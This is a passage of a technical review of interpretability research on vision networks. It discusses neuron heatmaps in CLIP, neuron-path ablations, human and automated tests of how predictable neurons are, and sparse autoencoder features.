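The sums run over later layers $l$, their heads $j$ and all tokens $p$. The attention weight $a_p^{l,j}$ is the share of the CLS token's attention that goes to token $p$, and the matrix $W^{l,j}$ determines what the head copies. The first bracket changes with the photograph, and the second is fixed after training. The formula omits layer normalisation, which the experiments include.

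The indirect effect covers every route through the later layers, including other MLP neurons. To measure it, Gandelsman and colleagues replace a neuron's values with their averages, run the rest of the network and record how the output changes.

### A bright patch that contributes little

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 at patch A and 2 at patch B, and two later heads read these patches. The fixed part of the formula, measured along the caption vector for "dog", is 3 for head 1 and −1 for head 2.

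| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 2 |
| Attention weight, head 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Attention weight, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Contribution to "dog" through head 1 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Contribution to "dog" through head 2 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Total | −0.12 | 1.16 |

The heatmap is three times as bright at A, but almost all the support for "dog" comes from B. Patch A counts slightly against "dog", because the head that attends most strongly to it turns the neuron's output in the opposite direction. Drawing the totals over the photograph would give a contribution map for one neuron and one caption, which could look quite different from the activation map.

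Outlier tokens need extra care in such a map because they often receive much of the CLS token's attention, which raises the contribution of any neuron active there. But layer normalisation divides each token by its spread before attention, so the same neuron output contributes less in a token with a very large norm, and attention weights alone would overstate its contribution.

### Which neurons matter, and how often

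Gandelsman and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 12 blocks and patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured classification accuracy on the validation set. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. In the larger ViT-L/14, the maximum drop in accuracy was smaller, and the losses were spread over more layers.

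For layer 9 of ViT-B/32, they compared the second-order and indirect effects:

| Effect replaced by its average | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The second-order test, which gives the 29.6% accuracy, subtracts the neurons' image-specific contributions at the output, where no later layer can compensate. When the neurons' values themselves are replaced, later layers can compensate, and accuracy is 52.3%. The second-order test is therefore a better measure of what the neurons normally contribute than of what the network would lose without them.

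Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the weaker effects with averages barely changed accuracy, while replacing each neuron's effect on just the 100 images where it was strongest lowered it significantly. A heatmap for a randomly chosen neuron and image will therefore usually show activity that hardly affects the output. Ranking images by the size of $\phi_k$ instead of by activation would select the images where the neuron changes the output most.

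The effect of a neuron also tends to point the same way whenever it is large. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues took the images with the largest effects and found the main direction $r_k$ along which these varied. They then approximated the effect on any image $x$ as

$$\phi_k(x) \approx c_k(x)\,r_k + b_k$$

where $c_k(x)$ is a single number for the image and $b_k$ is the average effect. Replacing all neurons in a layer with this approximation cost very little accuracy, although in layer 9 the main direction accounts for only about half the variance. The two results are compatible, probably because the errors of thousands of neurons partly cancel and a classification changes only if another class overtakes the winner.

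### Describing the direction in words

$r_k$ lies in the space of captions, so Gandelsman and colleagues could write it as a weighted sum of text vectors. They used the orthogonal matching pursuit algorithm to choose the texts from a large pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the top words include "snowy" and "frost". For neuron 2914, they include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects show both cars and boats.

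With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are meaningful, because a long enough list of texts can approximate almost any direction. The first four words may also leave out much of what a neuron contributes.

A better test used the descriptions to predict mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, the researchers picked the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that most affected its choice between the two. They collected the words most strongly tied to "deer" through these neurons and had a language model combine them with "dog" in captions that did not mention deer. An image generator turned the captions into pictures of dogs. CLIP classified 22.7% of the pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons.

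For four other pairs of classes, the rate was between 5.3 and 8.0 per 100. These attacks usually fail. For birds and frogs, the advantage over choosing words similar to the target class was no larger than the variation between runs. But the descriptions contain some information about how CLIP will treat new pictures.

### From neuron maps to segmentation

Gandelsman and colleagues also used the direction $r_k$ to choose which activation maps to combine when outlining an object. For each class name, they picked the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot product with the name's vector. They averaged these neurons' activation maps, rescaled the result to between 0 and 1 and marked everything above 0.5 as the object. The method needs no training on outlined objects.

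They tested it on ImageNet-Segmentation, which separates a labelled object from its background:

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 67.3% | 39.3% |
| Raw attention | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| Direct effects of attention heads (TextSpan) | 76.5% | 58.1% |
| Averaged neuron maps | 78.1% | 59.0% |

Plain activation maps slightly outperform the attention-head method when the neurons are chosen by their effect on the output. The published heatmaps also cover more of each object than those of the attention-head method, which tend to highlight a few distinctive parts.

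Because the sign is ignored, the 200 neurons can include some that push the output away from the class. For example, a neuron that responds to water and counts against "dog" would brighten the water in the dog's segmentation. The benchmark may also fail to reveal that a map isn't specific to the class, since each photograph has only one labelled object and a map that highlights any prominent object can score well.

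In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) used a harder test, PASCAL Context, which requires telling many classes apart. They studied a version of CLIP whose image network is a ResNet with a final attention layer in place of average pooling. Activation maps of selected neurons alone reached a mean IoU of 16.5%. Maps of what the attention heads contributed at each position reached 24.7%, and multiplying the two kinds of map gave 26.2%. These results can't be compared directly with the 59.0% above because the network and dataset differ, but activation maps alone were clearly not enough here.

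A specialised method for CLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 40.1% on the same dataset. The gap may come partly from the ResNet's coarser grid, which has one cell for every 32 pixels instead of 16, and partly from the method itself.

### What later work changed

A single direction per neuron works less well for CLIP's ResNet. Bu and Gandelsman found that accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9% when they used one direction for each neuron in the last convolutional layer. Four directions per neuron raised it to 70.0%, and one direction for each combination of neuron and attention head restored the full 70.7%.

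The last result follows from the algebra. A given head multiplies a given neuron's outgoing weights by the same matrix for every image, so only the size and sign of the contribution can vary. A neuron that feeds 48 heads contributes a mixture of 48 such fixed vectors, in proportions that depend on the image. Although the algebra does not require it, this mixture stays close to one direction in CLIP's vision transformer, but less so in its ResNet.

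Separating a neuron's effects by head can also reveal narrower meanings. One neuron had its largest effects on images of butterflies in general, but its effect through one head was largest on images of clothing with butterflies on it. An activation map cannot show this difference because the map is the same for every head.

This ResNet is also an exception to the expectation that convolutional networks don't need register neurons. Its final attention layer uses the last cell of the grid as a fixed target, and Bu and Gandelsman found a small set of neurons associated with that cell. Brightness in that corner of the grid may therefore have nothing to do with the photograph.

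In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of neurons in CLIP ViT-B/32 with those of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each token as a combination of directions from a much larger learned set. They set one neuron or feature at a time to a very high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed across a 5,000-word vocabulary.

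In the deeper layers, only about 10% to 15% of units moved the output strongly towards one word or a few. One autoencoder feature pushed it almost entirely to "dragon". In a sample of a quarter of the units in layer 11, neurons could steer the output towards about 50 of the words, and autoencoder features towards about 550. The proportion of steerable units was similar in both groups, so the features reached more words largely because there are more of them. The extreme activation values used in this test may never occur on real photographs, and a unit that fails it could still matter in combination with others.

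### Influential neuron paths

The second-order effect leaves out an MLP neuron's influence on MLP neurons in later layers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for neurons that matter jointly across layers. A neuron path has one hidden MLP neuron from each block, or 12 of the 36,864 in ViT-B/16. The search starts at the first block and, in each block, adds the neuron that most increases a joint score.

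For selected neurons with values $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the score is

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n w_n\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha w_1,\dots,\alpha w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the probability of the correct class. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the neurons go from zero to their normal values, and the integral adds up how sensitive the probability is to them along the way.

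The score multiplies every sensitivity by the sum of the neurons' values, so it doesn't measure the change in probability that the neurons cause. To get that change, each sensitivity has to be multiplied by its own neuron's value. Suppose two neurons have values of 10 and 1 and constant sensitivities of 0 and 0.2. Together they raise the probability by 0.2, but the score is 11 × 0.2 = 2.2, because it includes the first neuron's value even though that neuron has no effect. The reported score for ViT-L/32 is 1.0086, although no probability can change by more than 1.

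The removal experiments do not depend on interpreting the score. Wang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with that for two other ways of choosing one neuron per layer:

| Neurons removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | MAE ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active in each layer | +0.07% | −0.15% | +0.16% | −2.80% |
| Earlier gradient-based method | −0.50% | −1.24% | −1.41% | −15.67% |
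| Neuron path | −2.40% | −3.81% | −5.28% | −26.50% |

The most active neurons had almost no influence in the three networks trained with labels from the start, so the brightest heatmaps for a photograph would be a poor guide to which neurons determine its classification. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the path search uses the correct label to find neurons that support it, whereas activation is measured without the label. For the same reason, doubling the path neurons' values is not a practical way to improve a classifier, although it produced gains of 2.04% to 7.28%.

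Images of the same class often shared path neurons, and classes with similar meanings tended to have similar paths. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy held up well when they kept a few frequent path neurons per layer and randomly removed many of the others. They conclude that most neurons are redundant. But they identified the important neurons separately for each class, so the experiment does not show that one small set would work for all classes. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, the few neurons that were nearly enough to recognise one class were little help with the others.

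### Neurons that signal absence

A bright cell may also mark a place that lacks useful content. Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues examined three transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*. From the middle layers onwards, many background positions had nearly the same activation pattern, with a few very large values and the rest close to zero. In CLIP's vision transformer, the clearest examples of this pattern from 500 photographs had an average correlation of 0.996.

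In ConvNeXt, the pattern is mostly confined to one channel and appears at all background positions, so that channel's heatmap is bright around the object and dark on it. In CLIP's transformer, the pattern involves several coordinates of the token, and a few MLP neurons have outgoing weights that closely match it. Robinson and colleagues connect the pattern with outlier tokens, which researchers later moved by editing such neurons.

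They suggest that the pattern works as a mask, because layer normalisation shrinks everything else in the token. For example, after normalisation, the first two values of (2, 0, 1, 1) differ by 2.83. If the last value is 41 instead of 1, they differ by only 0.12, so their difference has little effect on the next layer.

The evidence that the pattern means "nothing useful here" comes mainly from where it occurs, but a channel that responds to uniform texture could have a similar map. A more direct test would be to add an object to the background and check whether the activity falls.

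*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of intervention to define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. This can happen when a neuron has positive weights for one pattern and negative weights for another. In a ResNet-50, for instance, image patches of Leonbergers suppressed a channel important for recognising Border Collies, another dog breed.

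For each neuron in a network's final layer before the classifier, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The table shows the average activation:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch chosen for low activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

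In the two convolutional networks, the chosen patches suppressed the neurons far more than random ones did. The transformer's values changed in the same direction, but they are on a different scale, so the sizes of the drops are not comparable.

Hesse and colleagues also tested "NOT" terms from compositional explanations, such as "NOT road". Patches showing the negated concepts lowered activation no more than random patches did. "NOT road" means that the neuron's active region excludes roads, not that roads suppress the neuron.

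Top-activating images rarely reveal this kind of suppression, because the suppressing concept is missing from them. The lowest-activating images are more informative, as long as the values are recorded before ReLU or GELU, because an ordinary heatmap barely distinguishes a patch that suppresses the neuron from one that has no effect on it.

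## Can people predict what activates a neuron? A test on nine networks

A description of a neuron is most useful if it helps someone predict which new images will activate the neuron. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether ordinary people can make such predictions from example images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons in nine networks.

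### The task

The networks are GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/32, CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. They range from 6.8 million parameters in GoogLeNet to 89 million in ConvNeXt-B.

The researchers chose 84 neurons from each network, each time drawing a layer at random and then a neuron from that layer. Drawing from all neurons together would have favoured late layers, which tend to have more neurons. In the two ViTs, they used only MLP layers, following Ghiasi and colleagues.

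In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant also saw two new photographs between the two sets, one strongly activating and one weakly activating, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Some participants saw natural photographs as references, while others saw images synthesised for the neuron.

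The results are based on the 76,000 responses that passed the quality checks. Each neuron received 30 responses per condition, so a score of 80% for a single neuron has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Averages for whole networks are more precise.

To build 20 standard trials for a neuron, the researchers took its 180 most activating images as references and the next 20 as test images. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so the strongly activating test image in each trial came from the top 0.02%.

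### About 80% in every network

With natural photographs, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials for all nine networks. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, although ConvNeXt and the ViTs scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues tested enough neurons to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could have missed smaller ones. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but neurons in the more accurate networks were not easier to predict.

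Synthesised images helped people less than photographs did in all seven convolutional networks. The researchers did not test synthesised images for the ViTs because they distrusted the method Ghiasi and colleagues had used to make them. One step of that method adds so much noise that it amounts to a random search for activating images, but the results were unintelligible without it. Ghiasi and colleagues had relied on these images to argue that GELU outputs are easier to interpret than attention coordinates. That comparison may still hold because they used the same method for both, but the images are weaker evidence about what any one neuron responds to.

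Part of the 80% may not come from knowing what activates a neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks but took the "strongly activating" references from the middle of each neuron's ranking. These references were almost uninformative, while the weakly activating ones stayed informative. Participants still scored above 50%, presumably by ruling out the test image that resembled the weakly activating references.

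| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative strong references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 58% | 57% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the second row from the first and conclude that the ViT is more interpretable, reversing the original ranking. But the ResNet had less room to improve on its baseline, and the two networks are level in the last row, which adjusts for this. It is also debatable whether the baseline should count as an artefact, since knowing what a neuron does not respond to is still some knowledge about it, though limited.

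### Less extreme images

For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing less extreme test images. They kept the same references but took the strongly activating image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations, and the weakly activating one from correspondingly less extreme low activations.

An image at the 99th percentile activates the neuron more than 99% of photographs do, although about 12,800 images in the training set rank above it. Even this change caused a steep drop in accuracy with natural references, and with synthesised references accuracy fell almost to 50%. Accuracy fell further at the lower percentiles. The neurons that were easiest to predict in the standard trials were not reliably the ones that stayed predictable.

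The harder trials could be unfair if a neuron responds to different things at high and moderate activation. The researchers checked 15 neurons and found that the distribution of activations tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This only partly addresses the concern, because all 15 neurons come from GoogLeNet, which was not part of the harder test, and a smooth distribution can still combine two kinds of image. For example, a neuron could respond to cats with values from 4 to 8 and to cars with values from 2 to 6, with no gap between them.

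Whichever explanation is right, top-activating images are a poor guide to what activates a neuron moderately. This matters for heatmaps because a photograph that wasn't chosen for activating the neuron will rarely be among its top images. Someone who has labelled a neuron "dog" from its top 20 images has little basis for applying that label to a moderately bright patch in the heatmap of a holiday photograph.

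Depth made little difference in most networks, but in the CLIP ResNet and the CLIP ViT, neurons in later layers were clearly easier to predict than those in earlier ones.

### Predicting images and predicting places

Participants judged whole images and never saw an activation map, so the experiment measured how predictable neurons are but did not test whether heatmaps help. For example, the top images for a neuron that responds to feathers would mostly show birds, along with beaks, claws and greenery. A participant who concluded that the neuron responds to birds, or even to greenery, could still choose the right image nearly every time. A heatmap could reveal the mistake by showing whether the neuron is active on the feathers or the leaves.

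For the convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the appearance of a neuron's maps was related to its score. Neurons with sharp local contrast in their maps were no easier to predict, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 depending on the network. Neurons with mostly empty maps were not reliably easier either, so a neat, compact highlight does not mean that people will understand the neuron.

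The experiment by Colin and colleagues comes closer to testing maps. They showed participants nine top-activating photographs with a heatmap for each, plus a synthesised image, and asked them to click where the same pattern appeared in a new photograph. In other trials, they asked for a short written description. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The heatmaps came from RISE, which covers random parts of an image many times and records how the response changes. They show which regions matter to a response, so they are related to activation maps but not identical. The units were features found by a sparse autoencoder, described below, not neurons. All participants saw heatmaps, so the experiment does not measure how much the heatmaps helped.

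A click scores 100 at the brightest point of the new photograph's heatmap and 50 where the heatmap equals its own average:

| Transformer | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
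| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could evidently use the examples to learn where a feature would appear. But they judged their own understanding poorly, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the least agreement.

The supervised ViT-B's lead over the other networks of its size may be partly due to how the researchers chose the features. They used ImageNet photographs and picked the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet labels, which may favour networks trained with labels. They also excluded features active on more than 10% of patches, so the result does not contradict Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that maps from the last block are nearly uniform.

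Networks with more concentrated heatmaps had higher click scores, with a correlation of 0.91. Colin and colleagues measured concentration with

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A map of (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 and a map of (0, 0, 0, 4) scores 1.

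The scoring rule does not seem to produce this relation. A score of 50 corresponds to the average brightness of a heatmap, but random clicks would not average 50. If 80% of a heatmap lies below its average, as can happen when the highlight is small, random clicks average 35. Random guessing would therefore lower the scores of concentrated features.

The link between concentration and understanding here need not conflict with its absence in the 2023 experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Concentration should help more when people have to point at a place than when they choose between two images. The later result also compares averages for only six networks, so it gives little evidence about whether a concentrated feature is easier to understand than a diffuse one within the same network.

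### An automated score for 835 networks

The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000, so testing every neuron in a large network this way would be too expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that compares images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed this idea, calling it "in-silico psychophysics".

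The program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a test image $q$ and the references in $E$. The estimated probability of choosing correctly between the strong test image $q^+$ and the weak one $q^-$ is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

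where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The published value of $\alpha$ is 0.16, which cannot be right with the formula as written. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket cannot exceed 4 and $p$ cannot exceed about 0.65, yet many neurons score 0.99. The program probably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying. For example, similarities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, in the order of the formula, make the bracket 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.92 with division and 0.52 with multiplication.

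The score agrees well with the human results. Their correlation is 0.80 for single neurons, close to the ceiling of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The researchers also used the score to pick new neurons, the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and ran the human task on them. People did best on the neurons ranked easiest and worst on those ranked hardest.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Network averages range only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best neurons score about equally well in every network, so most of the difference between networks comes from the lower-scoring neurons. The networks with the widest spread have a separate group of neurons that score barely above chance.

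More accurate networks tend to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The same trade-off appeared in one ResNet-50 during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple patterns, such as colours, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

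The larger sample also shows more clearly how scores change with depth. On average, they start high, dip in the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score is 0.85 across the averages of 30 groups of layers. Averaging hides the variation within each group, so depth is a much weaker predictor of the score of any particular layer.

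The program represents each map by its spatial average, so, like the original participants, it has no information about where in an image the neuron responds. It would rate the feather neuron favourably whether the neuron responds to feathers or leaves.

### When a feature is spread over several neurons

The 2023 experiment and the automated survey of 835 networks both use the single neuron as the unit of analysis. Superposition is a reason to doubt this choice, because if a feature is spread over several neurons and has none of its own, no single-neuron heatmap will show it clearly.

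Suppose two neurons respond to a car with the values (1, 0), to grass with (0, 1) and to sky with (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron's map is bright on cars and sky, and the second's is bright on grass and sky. Each neuron looks polysemantic, and neither singles out the sky, although the network consistently represents it as a combination of both neurons' activations.

Zimmermann and colleagues accept that their experiment assumes one feature per neuron, but argue that the approach cannot be entirely misguided because people predict neuron activations well above chance. The axis-rotation test on AlexNet supports them, although it compared neurons only with random mixtures of neurons, not with carefully chosen ones.

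The automated scores are higher in wider layers, which is some indirect evidence for superposition. The correlation between width and score is 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but it comes from only five groups, and wide layers may differ in other ways, such as depth.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover features that superposition has spread over many neurons. It learns from the activations of one layer and leaves the original network unchanged. In the version used by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, it computes

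$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

where $x$ is a token and $z$ is a longer list of feature values. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights and the constant vector $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature.

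The limit on active features makes the answer useful. In the example above, a patch with the values (2.8, 2.8) could be sky at strength 4, or a car and grass at strength 2.8 each. An SAE limited to one feature can only represent the patch as sky. That is usually a sensible interpretation, but it would be wrong for a patch that contains a car on grass.

Features give heatmaps in the same way as neurons do. The SAE processes each patch token separately, so the values of feature $j$ over 196 patches form a 14 by 14 grid that can be enlarged and coloured. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such grids in *NeuronEye* to find the patches that matter to a question about an image. They call the features "neurons", which can be confusing because the original network has no such units.

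Feature maps are much emptier than neuron maps. For ViT-B/16, Colin and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 features, of which at most 38 could be active at each patch. One photograph therefore produces at most 7,448 non-zero values across 7,680 maps, an average of less than one bright cell per map. A feature may still be present where its cell is dark, because it could have ranked 39th at that patch. The maps also omit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was up to 15% of the variance in the SAEs that Kim and colleagues accepted.

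Some feature maps need the same caution as neuron maps. Kim and colleagues found a feature in an early ViT layer that responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Moving the photograph by a few pixels could push the corner across a patch boundary and darken the map. Other features are active in particular rows or columns of the grid, reflecting position more than content. A feature in a later layer is active on the foreheads of various animals, even though they look very different.

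### Are features easier to understand than neurons?

Kim and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a ViT. They mixed displays of the two and rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated SAE features clearly higher than neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally lower for middle layers than for early and late ones.

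This is good evidence that the SAEs help, but the comparison may overstate how much. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream, so the "raw neurons" appear to be residual-stream coordinates. Hidden MLP units, which have their own nonlinearity, would probably have been a stronger baseline. The raters also judged whether a display made sense to them, which is easier than predicting which new images activate a unit.

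A second comparison does not depend on anyone's impression. Kim and colleagues selected a small set of units in each layer and measured how much of the network's score for a class these units could account for by themselves. The table shows averages over sets of different sizes:

| Units | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

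Randomly chosen features accounted for only 27% to 30%, so the advantage depends on which features are chosen. A prediction therefore seems to involve fewer features than neurons. The calculation averages each unit over all patches, so it does not test whether feature maps mark the right parts of the image.

The automated scores were more mixed for convolutional networks. In one GoogLeNet layer, neurons scored 0.912 and SAE features scored between about 0.90 and 0.92, so Zimmermann and colleagues saw no strong benefit from SAEs. In a ResNet-50 layer that was harder to interpret, neurons averaged 0.854 and SAE features averaged up to 0.922. That highest average came from an SAE with ten times as many features as the layer had neurons, and it fell to 0.892 when more features could be active at once.

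These results suggest trying single neurons first in a network such as GoogLeNet, and using an SAE more readily for a transformer's residual stream. The comparisons don't show which is better for hidden MLP units. Joseph and colleagues found that similar proportions of neurons and SAE features in CLIP were steerable, which is another reason not to assume that a feature is always the better unit.

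### Are transformer neurons more polysemantic?

Kim and colleagues write that ViTs are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. They cite earlier papers for this, and their own experiments include only transformers.

The prediction studies offer some support. The ViTs scored below GoogLeNet with human participants, and the CLIP ViT, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 ranked lowest of the original nine networks in the automated test. But ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so its low rank suggests that something other than attention is responsible. Accuracy is one possible explanation, because newer networks are more accurate and more accurate networks tend to score lower. The score also fell during the training of a single ResNet-50, so it can fall without a change of architecture.

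However, linear layers, the kind that make up a transformer's MLP, had slightly higher automated scores than convolutional layers, and in the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, ResNet-50 no longer led ViT-B/32. An earlier study by members of the same team found that superposition affects some convolutional networks more than others, so comparing single neurons can hide differences between networks.

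Predictability measures polysemanticity only indirectly, since a neuron with two obvious meanings can be easier to predict than one with a single subtle meaning. A better test would be to train a ViT and a convolutional network with equally wide layers on the same images to similar accuracy, then have people group the highlighted regions in each neuron's activating images by content. The number of groups would be a direct count of the neuron's meanings, and including images that activate it moderately would reveal meanings that don't appear in the top images.
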